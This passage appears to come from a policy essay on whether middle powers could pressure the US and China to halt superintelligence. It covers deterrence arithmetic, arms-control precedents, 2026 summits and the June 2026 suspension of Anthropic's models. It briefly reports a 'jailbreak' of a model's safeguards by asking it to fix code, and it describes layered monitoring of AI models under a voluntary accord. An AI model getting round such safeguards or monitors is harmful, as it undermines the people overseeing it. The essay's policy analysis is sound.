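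Delaney thinks development might continue in hardened underground sites or across many scattered ones. That would be slow and expensive, but the project would be harder to inspect if the two sides later reached an agreement.

### When would a threat be believable?

Suppose a superpower has crossed a red line, and a middle power is deciding whether to attack. Let *h* be the chance that the superpower's ASI would destroy the country or its independence, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *c* be the cost of attacking, as a fraction of the loss of the whole country. Attacking is worthwhile only if

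*s* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose the government thinks its attack has a 6% chance of starting a war that destroys the country. It would also certainly lose its alliance and much of its trade, which it considers 9% as bad as the country's destruction. Then *c* is 6% + 9% = 15%. The table shows *s* × *h* for different beliefs.

| Chance that ASI would destroy the country or its independence | Attack has a 10% chance of preventing it | 20% chance | 40% chance |
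|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% | 36% |

Only three of the nine results exceed 15%. A government that thinks the danger is small would be bluffing if it threatened an attack, and a superpower could probably tell from its speeches and budget. A government nearly certain of disaster could make a believable threat even if the attack had only a 20% chance of success.

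In the earlier example, a superpower that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% expected to gain 5 points by racing alone. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone will carry out the threat, it would have to lose more than 20 points from an attack to change its decision, which is twice what it would lose if its rival won the race. If it thinks the chance is 80%, a loss of more than 6.25 points is enough.

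A coalition makes these numbers worse in one respect, because each member would prefer that another attack first. Every member would benefit if an attack prevented ASI, but the country that carried it out would probably suffer most of the retaliation. Members could share the attacker's economic losses, but they could not easily replace an American security guarantee.

### British and French nuclear weapons

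SIPRI estimated in early 2025 that France had about 290 nuclear warheads and Britain about 225. Both keep submarines at sea that could destroy many American or Chinese cities. France developed its arsenal to deter much stronger states, on the theory that an attacker would not accept such damage to conquer France.

This protects both countries well against invasion, but it does not mean they could use nuclear weapons to stop AI research. To carry out the threat, France would have to kill huge numbers of people, and expect the same in return, before ASI had done any harm. In the formula above, *c* would be close to 100%, so no combination of beliefs would make the attack worthwhile. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann also found, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), that nuclear states have historically been no better than others at forcing their opponents to change course.

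Nuclear weapons would better protect a state that had done something less drastic. If France carried out a cyberattack on an ASI project, its nuclear weapons would give the United States good reason not to bomb it in response. They would do little to deter the United States from imposing tariffs or ending military cooperation. They also might not protect Belgium or Canada unless France promised to defend those countries at the risk of a nuclear attack on Paris.

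Britain has less freedom than France because it draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, which also maintains them. It could fire them without American permission, but its force would deteriorate over the years if American support ended. India has about 180 warheads and can reach all of China, but none of its operational missiles can reach the American mainland. The nuclear members might therefore find it easier to threaten China than to threaten the United States, which would make it harder for them to treat the two countries equally.

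### Threatening an ally

For most of the likely members, the United States is a protector and China is at worst a rival. A country has more to lose by threatening a protector than an enemy. If the country in the example had no alliance or trade with the superpower, *c* would fall from 15% to 6%, and five of the nine results would exceed it instead of three. But the risk of war with an enemy might be higher, which would cancel some of the difference.

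A superpower usually has the advantage in disputes with allies that depend on it. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States forced them to withdraw largely by refusing to support the pound. But a weaker ally can sometimes win by threatening to withhold something its allies value. Iceland has no army, and in the 1970s it got Britain to accept its 200-mile fishing limit, partly by threatening to close the NATO base at Keflavik. But Iceland cared far more about fish than Britain did, whereas an American government might think ASI mattered at least as much to it as to any ally.

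Threats of this kind are believable because a country can carry them out on its own territory without an armed attack. Germany could close American bases, Australia could end its part in joint intelligence work, and the United Arab Emirates could switch off American data centres inside its borders, though some of these steps would break contracts or treaties. Non-nuclear states with good cyber forces could also threaten covert sabotage, but a secret capability is hard to demonstrate without giving the target a chance to fix the weakness.

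Withdrawing cooperation might not stop an ASI project. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003, and the United States invaded from the south instead.

### How a threat could lead to war

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that rational states might fight over ASI, even though a deal would leave both better off, because of two problems that the political scientist James Fearon identified in 1995. One is private information. A superpower has reason to hide how advanced its research is, and a coalition has reason to exaggerate what it would do to stop it, so either could misjudge the other.

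The other problem, which Delaney considers more important, is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. The Vassal's Wager has the same weakness, since nobody could hold a superpower with ASI to its promises. Inspections would reduce the problem of private information, but a deal would have to stop the research itself to solve the commitment problem.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three ways fear of a rival's AGI could lead to preventive war, and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If they are right, a coalition that sabotaged only the leader could make war more likely, because the leader would see its rival catching up and might attack while still ahead.

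## Can a treaty influence great powers that have not signed it?

Middle powers could also try to make the superpowers less willing to race towards ASI by persuading them that it is more dangerous than they think. In the earlier example, a superpower that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% expected to gain 5 points by racing alone. If middle powers convinced its leaders that the risk was 10%, this gain would disappear, as it would under a 5-point penalty, but with less danger of retaliation.

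Persuading one superpower of the danger achieves less if the other is racing too, because even a worried government would then keep racing. Each has to believe that the other would also stop, and a treaty with inspections could help convince them.

### Three treaties that weaker states promoted

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that states stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He withdrew the proposal after more countries abstained on part of it than supported it. But he tried again every year, and in 1961 the General Assembly adopted his resolution unanimously. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring any. In return, the five promised to negotiate on disarmament.

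President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but France announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. It mostly did, although in the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium and backed out only under American pressure. China felt less bound, and American officials believe it gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

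Canada started the Mine Ban Treaty without waiting for the great powers. In 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. This avoided the disarmament conference in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and did not sign when the organisers refused. Russia, China and India did not sign either.

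The treaty still seems to have affected some of them. The United States has hardly used such mines since 1991, and in 2014 it promised to follow the treaty's main rules outside the Korean peninsula. China stopped exporting them. But the United States had suspended its own exports in 1992, so the treaty does not explain all of this restraint. Donald Trump dropped the American promise in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

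Five European members of the Mine Ban Treaty, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. All of them border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. They had accepted the ban while they thought they could defend themselves without mines. By contrast, most members of a coalition against ASI could not build ASI for their own defence, so a frightened member would be more likely to seek protection from a superpower that could.

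The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The United States took the treaty seriously enough to ask countries in 2020 to withdraw their ratifications. A few pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. SIPRI estimates that China's grew from about 350 warheads in early 2021 to about 600 in early 2025.

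| Treaty | What the great powers wanted | Military value to them of what they would give up | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | To stop others getting nuclear weapons | None, because they kept theirs | Fairly easy at declared sites, harder at secret ones |
| Mine Ban Treaty | To keep mines for a few uses | Modest | Easy, because mines injure people and leave evidence |
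| Nuclear prohibition treaty | To keep their nuclear weapons | Very high | Hard, because warheads are small |
| A ban on ASI | At present, to win the race | Possibly decisive | Easy to find large data centres, hard to see how they are used |

Great-power interest explains most of the difference. Ireland succeeded because it asked the nuclear powers for something they were already coming to want. Verification matters less than it might seem, since the superpowers found ways to count each other's missiles once both wanted limits. On the first two counts, a ban on ASI currently looks most like the nuclear prohibition treaty.

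There are two reasons to expect a treaty on ASI to do better than a ban on nuclear weapons. Nobody has ASI yet, so no government would have to dismantle an arsenal it relies on. And ASI might destroy the country that built it, which a nuclear warhead in storage is very unlikely to do. States have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995, after campaigning by Sweden and the Red Cross, they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, and the United States cancelled a laser weapon it was developing. But armies did not need blinding lasers, whereas many people in Washington think the United States needs the best AI.

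### Is a wartime alliance a better comparison?

MIRI thinks non-proliferation is a misleading model for its draft treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries, while the countries that already had them keep them. MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing ASI, and to restrict the research that leads to it. Anyone who cheated would then have to hide years of research as well as the final training run.

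MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) draws a comparison with defensive alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

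According to MIRI, such alliances explain why the United States and China might cooperate despite their mistrust. A common threat can outweigh a rivalry, and countries will make great sacrifices to defeat it, though MIRI expects preventing ASI to require far smaller ones than the Second World War did.

The comparison also explains why MIRI does not want to rely on deterrence. In the scenario MIRI imagines, one superpower is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it, but some companies and states are still tempted by the possible rewards. Treaty members would therefore have to make ASI impossible to build, just as the Allies had to defeat Germany and not merely deter it. The Allies also planned for peace during the war, designing a new financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. MIRI similarly wants governments to use a halt to solve the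 problems that made it necessary.

MIRI accepts that critics could call the threat from ASI unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time. In most of its examples, though, the enemy was already attacking. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany for almost two years and changed sides only when Germany invaded. An equally convincing demonstration of what ASI can do might come too late. A smaller accident might persuade governments earlier, but they might also just improve security at AI companies and let development continue.

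A more serious difference is that the United States and China are the most likely builders of ASI. The American-Soviet alliance faced a threat from a third party, Nazi Germany, and neither ally could have created that threat by secretly breaking the alliance. Under a halt, each superpower might hope to gain a decisive advantage by secretly building ASI while the other complied.

By MIRI's own dates, none of the alliances it cites lasted more than about ten years, but it says a halt might have to last for decades. Venice, for example, left the Holy League in 1573, two years after the league's victory at Lepanto, to make a separate peace with the Ottomans. The alliances therefore help explain why rivals might sign a treaty, but the NPT, which has permanent inspectors, is a better guide to how to keep them in it.

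### Does arms control work only between equals?

Some people think the superpowers will agree to nothing until they are evenly matched. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that in every bilateral treaty on strategic weapons, either the two sides were already equal or one accepted a disadvantage because it had concluded that it could not win. He knows of no case where states of unequal strength regulated a critical technology and the leader gave up its overall advantage. SALT II, START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, set the same caps for both sides.

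Both superpowers have recently behaved as this view predicts. Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

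Older agreements fit less neatly.

| Agreement | Balance of power at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain had the largest navy, but the United States could outbuild it | Britain accepted equality with the United States, and Japan accepted three fifths of their battleship tonnage |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States had six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union | Both stopped testing in the atmosphere but could continue underground |
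| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Extremely unequal | Most countries agreed never to have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States had just ended a large programme of its own accord | The Soviet Union signed and secretly expanded its programme |

Britain did give up its lead at sea, but partly because it could not afford to keep it. Japan's consent fits Mahmood's second pattern, and Japan left the naval treaty in 1936. The United States gave up biological weapons while it was ahead because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap alternative. The test ban slowed American and Soviet work on nuclear weapons without threatening the American lead.

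The claim is therefore too strong for arms control in general, but it holds fairly well for weapons that both sides think will decide who is stronger. Whether it applies to ASI depends on what leaders believe. They would see giving up ASI as losing a decisive advantage if they expect it to obey whoever builds it, but not if they expect nobody to be able to control it. Persuading Washington of the danger would thus weaken this objection as well.

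Mahmood reports that American policymakers would like to extend their lead over China, which some estimates put at 6–12 months, to as much as two years before they negotiate. They hope China would then accept a deal quickly, before the terms got even worse. This might work, but extending the lead takes time, and the leading American company might be close to ASI by then. The plan might also fail because, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind has more reason to keep racing when the leader pauses.

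The US and Chinese governments may not agree about who is ahead in AI. Trump says the United States leads by a lot. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If each government expects its position to improve with time, neither will hurry to sign a treaty.

### What the superpowers have said and done

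Scientists and campaigners asked for binding limits first. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to forbid some uses and behaviours of AI. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, along with more than 100,000 other people. The first appeal's deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not agreed on red lines.

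Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration.

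Pressure then came from the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just quit the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*).

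This helps middle powers argue that ASI is dangerous, because they can now quote the developers themselves. But the companies did not promise to stop, and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), by ABC News, quotes Sarah Kreps, who thinks aggressive joint action is very difficult because the United States and China both value AI in their competition with each other.

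Trump was not persuaded. On 24 September, the day he received Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (post reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always remain under human control. The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and ABC News reports that they planned a follow-up exchange for November.

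A few days later Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to hoaxes. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson rejecting a moratorium. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans that month, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

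Later that day Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

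The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on what companies may build. OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products on the day it signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The outside auditors would for now answer to the companies and not to any government, but they could be useful later, since a treaty would need people who know how to inspect a frontier company.

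Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but contained no arms-control commitments, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026) wrote in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* that the three governments' accounts of the meeting showed "more symbolism than substance".

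Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI. On his way home, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails, even minimal ones, would be good, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. This is a small shift from September, when Trump had talked about hoaxes. It might mean very little, but it suggests that his view is not completely fixed.

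Xi's position sounds closer to the coalition's, but a government can promise to keep AI under human control and still try to build ASI. His government has not offered to limit the size of Chinese training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This proposal is closer to a red line than the accord is, but it would let developers continue towards ASI in stages and does not specify who would enforce the limits.

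### Has any government backed a ban?

No government or national parliament appears to have formally endorsed a ban on ASI. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but the British government had not adopted their position. In a message for the start of 2024, Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty to regulate the development and use of AI, not to prohibit ASI.

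The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national security and does not limit how capable AI may become, so a country could build ASI without breaking it.

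The lack of government support is a bigger problem for the coalition than the absence of the superpowers. Canada had dozens of willing governments when it invited them to Ottawa, and Ireland had at least one. Supporters of a ban must first find a government that will propose it. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman on the Shenzhen summit, warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the superpowers. That dependence helps explain why none has volunteered to propose a ban.

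### What middle powers could prepare

If the superpowers changed their minds after an accident, they might have only months to write a treaty. Middle powers could do some of the work beforehand. When negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention stalled in 1992, Australia presented a complete compromise text, and governments finished the treaty that year. MIRI has already drafted a treaty on ASI, but the draft puts the United States and China in charge. A government could revise it with lawyers and diplomats who know what other states would accept.

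Ways to check an agreement take longer to prepare. In 1976 Sweden helped start an international group of scientists who worked out how to detect secret nuclear explosions with seismometers. They tested a worldwide network in the 1980s, when a complete ban on nuclear tests was still politically impossible. Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and based much of its monitoring system on that work. The treaty has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

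Middle powers could do the same for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and a few governments could build a data centre where American and Chinese engineers try to get around each other's inspection methods. This would cost very little compared with an embargo, would not antagonise anyone much, and would be useful even to governments that only want to check safety standards.

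Middle powers could also provide inspectors, although not all of them would be acceptable to both the United States and China. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used a United Nations inspection team to spy on the Iraqi government, and China would probably suspect British or Australian inspectors of working for Washington. Inspectors from Singapore, Switzerland or Brazil might face less suspicion, but they would need years of training, and most people with the right skills now work for American and Chinese companies.

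A neutral venue for talks is the easiest thing for middle powers to offer and probably the least valuable. Switzerland and Austria have hosted arms-control talks for decades, but Trump and Xi did not need a neutral host when they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026.

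## Would enough governments join, and stay in under pressure?

Hosting talks or testing inspection methods would be a small burden for a middle power. An embargo against a superpower would be a large one, so governments would be much more tempted to leave the work to others. Those that joined might later defect, because a superpower could offer any one of them more than its share of the embargo's benefit.

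### One country's decision

Suppose a member of the coalition believes there is a chance *h* that ASI would destroy it or end its independence. It counts this as a loss equal to 20 years of its GDP. The coalition has a chance *P* of preventing ASI, and would lose a tenth of that chance if this country left. Staying is then worth

*h* × (*P* ÷ 10) × 20 = 2*hP*

years of GDP.

The superpower has imposed tariffs that cost the country 3% of its GDP a year. The country expects them to last four years, so leaving would save it 12% of one year's GDP. The superpower also offers a reward for leaving, such as access to its best AI, worth another 8%. The table shows what staying is worth, as a share of one year's GDP, and what the country would do.

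| Chance that ASI would be disastrous for the country | Coalition has a 10% chance of success | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2%, leaves | 5%, leaves | 10%, leaves |
| 30% | 6%, leaves | 15%, leaves only if offered the reward | 30%, stays |
| 90% | 18%, leaves only if offered the reward | 45%, stays | 90%, stays |

A government that thinks the danger is small would leave even a strong coalition, and one that is nearly certain of disaster might still accept a reward for leaving a weak one. The decision also depends on how bad the government thinks the disaster would be. If it counted the disaster as a loss of 100 years of GDP, it would refuse the reward in eight of the nine cases.

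In the middle case, staying is worth only 3% of GDP more to a member than escaping the tariffs, so the superpower could get it to leave by offering any reward above 3%. If the coalition has 30 members of the same size and opinion, one departure would make them lose a combined 450% of a single member's yearly GDP. The other 29 could outbid the superpower by paying about 0.17% of GDP each, but doing so would give every member a reason to threaten to leave.

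Departures could also set off a chain reaction. Each one reduces the coalition's chance of success, so staying would be worth 13.5% of GDP to the remaining members after the first departure, 12.2% after the second and 10.9% after the third. The last figure is less than the tariffs would cost, so the superpower would need to bribe only three of the 30 countries, and the rest would leave without a bribe. A government that foresaw this would have a much stronger reason to stay, because the third departure would end the coalition's chance of success instead of reducing it by a tenth. But it would also need to trust 27 other governments to foresee the same thing.

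### Tariffs, protection and technology

The United States has recently used tariffs against single countries for political ends, with mixed results. In August 2025 it raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50% to punish India for buying Russian oil. Donald Trump cut the rate to 18% in February 2026, saying that India had agreed to stop. He also put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025 and demanded that Brazil end the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and in November Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods that had become expensive in American shops. India's response matters more to the coalition, which would struggle to reach its population threshold without India.

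Canada is under pressure too. In September 2026 The Logic, a Canadian business site, reported American bans on Canadian alcohol and other imports.

A superpower might be able to block EU sanctions by winning over a single EU government, because all 27 must agree to impose them. In 2022 Hungary held up a ban on Russian oil until the others exempted oil that arrived by pipeline. The EU decides on tariffs by a qualified majority, which is harder for one government to block.

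Losing military protection is a stronger threat for countries with dangerous neighbours. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit from an American destroyer that might have been carrying nuclear weapons, and the next year the United States suspended its promise to defend the country. New Zealand has kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships ever since. The ban was popular and New Zealand had no hostile state nearby, whereas South Korea or Estonia would risk far more by losing American protection.

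The United States can also offer rewards. From April 2026 the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, invited companies to propose export packages of chips, data storage, models and security tools. Some of these packages would become the government's standard offer to allies.

In May, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, and a month later the American government cut off access for the rest of the world. Serving each new customer takes chips that could serve another, so an AI company loses less than an ordinary software company would when it loses a foreign market. Leicht also expected the American government to bargain over AI access, trade and intelligence in a single negotiation.

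### The June 2026 cut-off

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It first gave the model only to selected American organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Brookings reports that this frustrated foreign diplomats. Anthropic then extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run power, water and health services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. On 9 June it launched two models, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, which has more safeguards, for everyone.

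Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order, which arrived on 12 June, covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor bugs. It then switched both models off for everybody.

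The government seems to have acted on a warning from Amazon. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. Several delegations talked to the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the models. At a private lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but that nobody made a binding commitment. Five months earlier, Canada's prime minister had called for middle powers to work together.

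On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the remaining restrictions. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

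There is little evidence that the US government meant to pressure its allies. A writer in The New World, a British magazine, thought it wanted to force Anthropic to submit, though she also called the order an attack on European users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, whose help the United States presumably wanted.

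The episode still showed how a superpower could punish one member of a coalition. The first order was too broad for that, because it shut out American customers as well. But a commerce secretary could remove Dutch banks and power companies from the list of 26 June without removing other countries' companies, and with almost no harm to the United States.

European governments objected to the cut-off but did not retaliate. While it was still in force, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission also said its laws were "not up for negotiation". CEPA, a research institute in Washington, warns that the "trusted partner" idea would make allies compete for places on a list that the United States could change at will. That competition would help a superpower that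 wanted to divide a coalition.

### How China answered the Netherlands

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 shows how quickly retaliation against a single middle power can work. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of the chip company under a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was moving technology out of Europe. The day before, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Wingtech was on the blacklist.

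Four days later China blocked exports from the Guangdong plant, which packaged about 70% of Nexperia's chips. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and the parts supplier Bosch cut working hours in Germany. The EU did not retaliate on the Netherlands' behalf.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the White House announced that China would let shipments resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, although a Dutch court's separate decision to remove the Chinese chief executive stayed in force. The Netherlands therefore reversed only part of what it had done, but the United States and China had settled part of a dispute over a Dutch company without the Dutch government.

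Australia resisted Chinese pressure for much longer. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and lobster. Australia did not back down, and its exporters found other buyers for much of what they sold. China removed most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Resisting was easier for Australia than for the Netherlands, because it is easier to find a new buyer for barley than a new supplier of chips that a factory needs urgently. Australia also had American support, which a coalition in conflict with the United States would not have.

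### Leicht's objections

Leicht praises the coalition plan's honest account of what it would take to stop a superpower. He thinks this account also shows that the plan is an "impossible sell", because it gives members no good way to stop partway and greatly rewards those that defect.

The first complaint is too strong for the period before the coalition reaches its thresholds, because members have no obligations to escape yet. It is much more convincing once an embargo has begun. A member that gave up after two years would have paid for the embargo and damaged its alliance, possibly without delaying ASI.

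Leicht also argues that the plan would require countries to use scarce leverage for the whole world's benefit. Middle-power governments are short of money and worried about their own position, so he expects them to distrust anyone who asks them to put the world first. Winter-Levy and his co-authors, for instance, want countries to use their positions in the chip supply chain to keep their own access to frontier AI. The Netherlands could threaten to stop servicing TSMC's machines either to get the best American models or to prevent anyone from building better ones, but it would struggle to do both.

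Supporters of prevention would reply that stopping ASI is also in the Dutch national interest, since the Netherlands would otherwise be destroyed or dominated along with everyone else. That is a good answer to a government that believes in the danger, but the Netherlands could still be tempted to let South Korea and Germany bear the burden of stopping ASI while it bargains for models.

His last objection is that Americans would find a prominent plan to constrain the United States from abroad "outright offensive." American safety advocates already have to deny that they want to import European rules. He adds that this perception has not spread yet, so he is predicting harm. His prediction looks somewhat weaker since September 2026, when the heads of the largest American AI companies, including Sam Altman, called for a slower pace, which made the worry harder to dismiss as European. But Trump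 dismissed it anyway, and a foreign embargo would give him a better argument for doing so.

Leicht warns that if AI ruined their economies, middle powers with strong positions in the chip supply chain might use those positions to halt AI development, even though this would be "economically suicidal". He sees this as a danger to avoid, but it suggests that governments that would reject the plan today might consider it after a few years of economic damage from AI.

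### Would penalties or conviction hold the coalition together?

One member of Amadori's team has conceded that the first version of the plan did not address the risk of a superpower tempting members away one at a time. He suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. He also thinks the coalition would need members that deeply believed in the danger, because it would be hard to bribe leaders who thought an American ASI would end their state even in the best case.

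In the middle case of the earlier example, a penalty worth more than 5% of a year's GDP would cancel the reward. But a democracy may accept a larger loss to leave an agreement. In 2016, British voters chose to leave the EU even though their finance ministry had forecast that this would make the economy about 6% smaller by 2030 than if Britain stayed.

The remaining members would also have to impose the penalty by restricting trade with a former partner while already in a trade war with a superpower, and each would prefer the others to do it. If several countries left together, those that remained might buy too little from them to hurt them. Heavy penalties could discourage governments from joining, especially any that doubted the others would stay.

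Members could instead pay a deposit into a common fund when they joined, and lose it if they left. The fund could compensate any member that a superpower singled out. A deposit would avoid a second trade war, but parliaments would probably agree to much less than 5% of GDP. That is more than twice what most European countries spent on defence a few years ago.

Conviction that ASI is very dangerous would do more than penalties to keep governments in the coalition, because it makes a bribe less attractive and sanctions more bearable. But it might not be enough unless leaders also believe that the coalition can stop ASI. In the table, a government 90% sure of disaster still takes the reward if the coalition has only a 10% chance of success.

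The next government would have to believe it too. Suppose that in each of 30 members there is a 10% chance that an election brings in a government that wants to leave. The chance that all 30 stay is then

0.9^30 ≈ 4%,

and on average three would leave, which is enough to start the chain reaction described above. A coalition that could survive the loss of several members would be safer. It would have to recruit well beyond its thresholds, so that losing India, for example, would not leave it with too few people.

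Neither reply is enough on its own. Penalties could keep a wavering member in for a while, but only if most of the others were already convinced.

### What governments are asking for

Few governments show signs of this conviction. The June cut-off alarmed governments mainly because they wanted the models back. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Brookings counts about 46 countries that are putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI.

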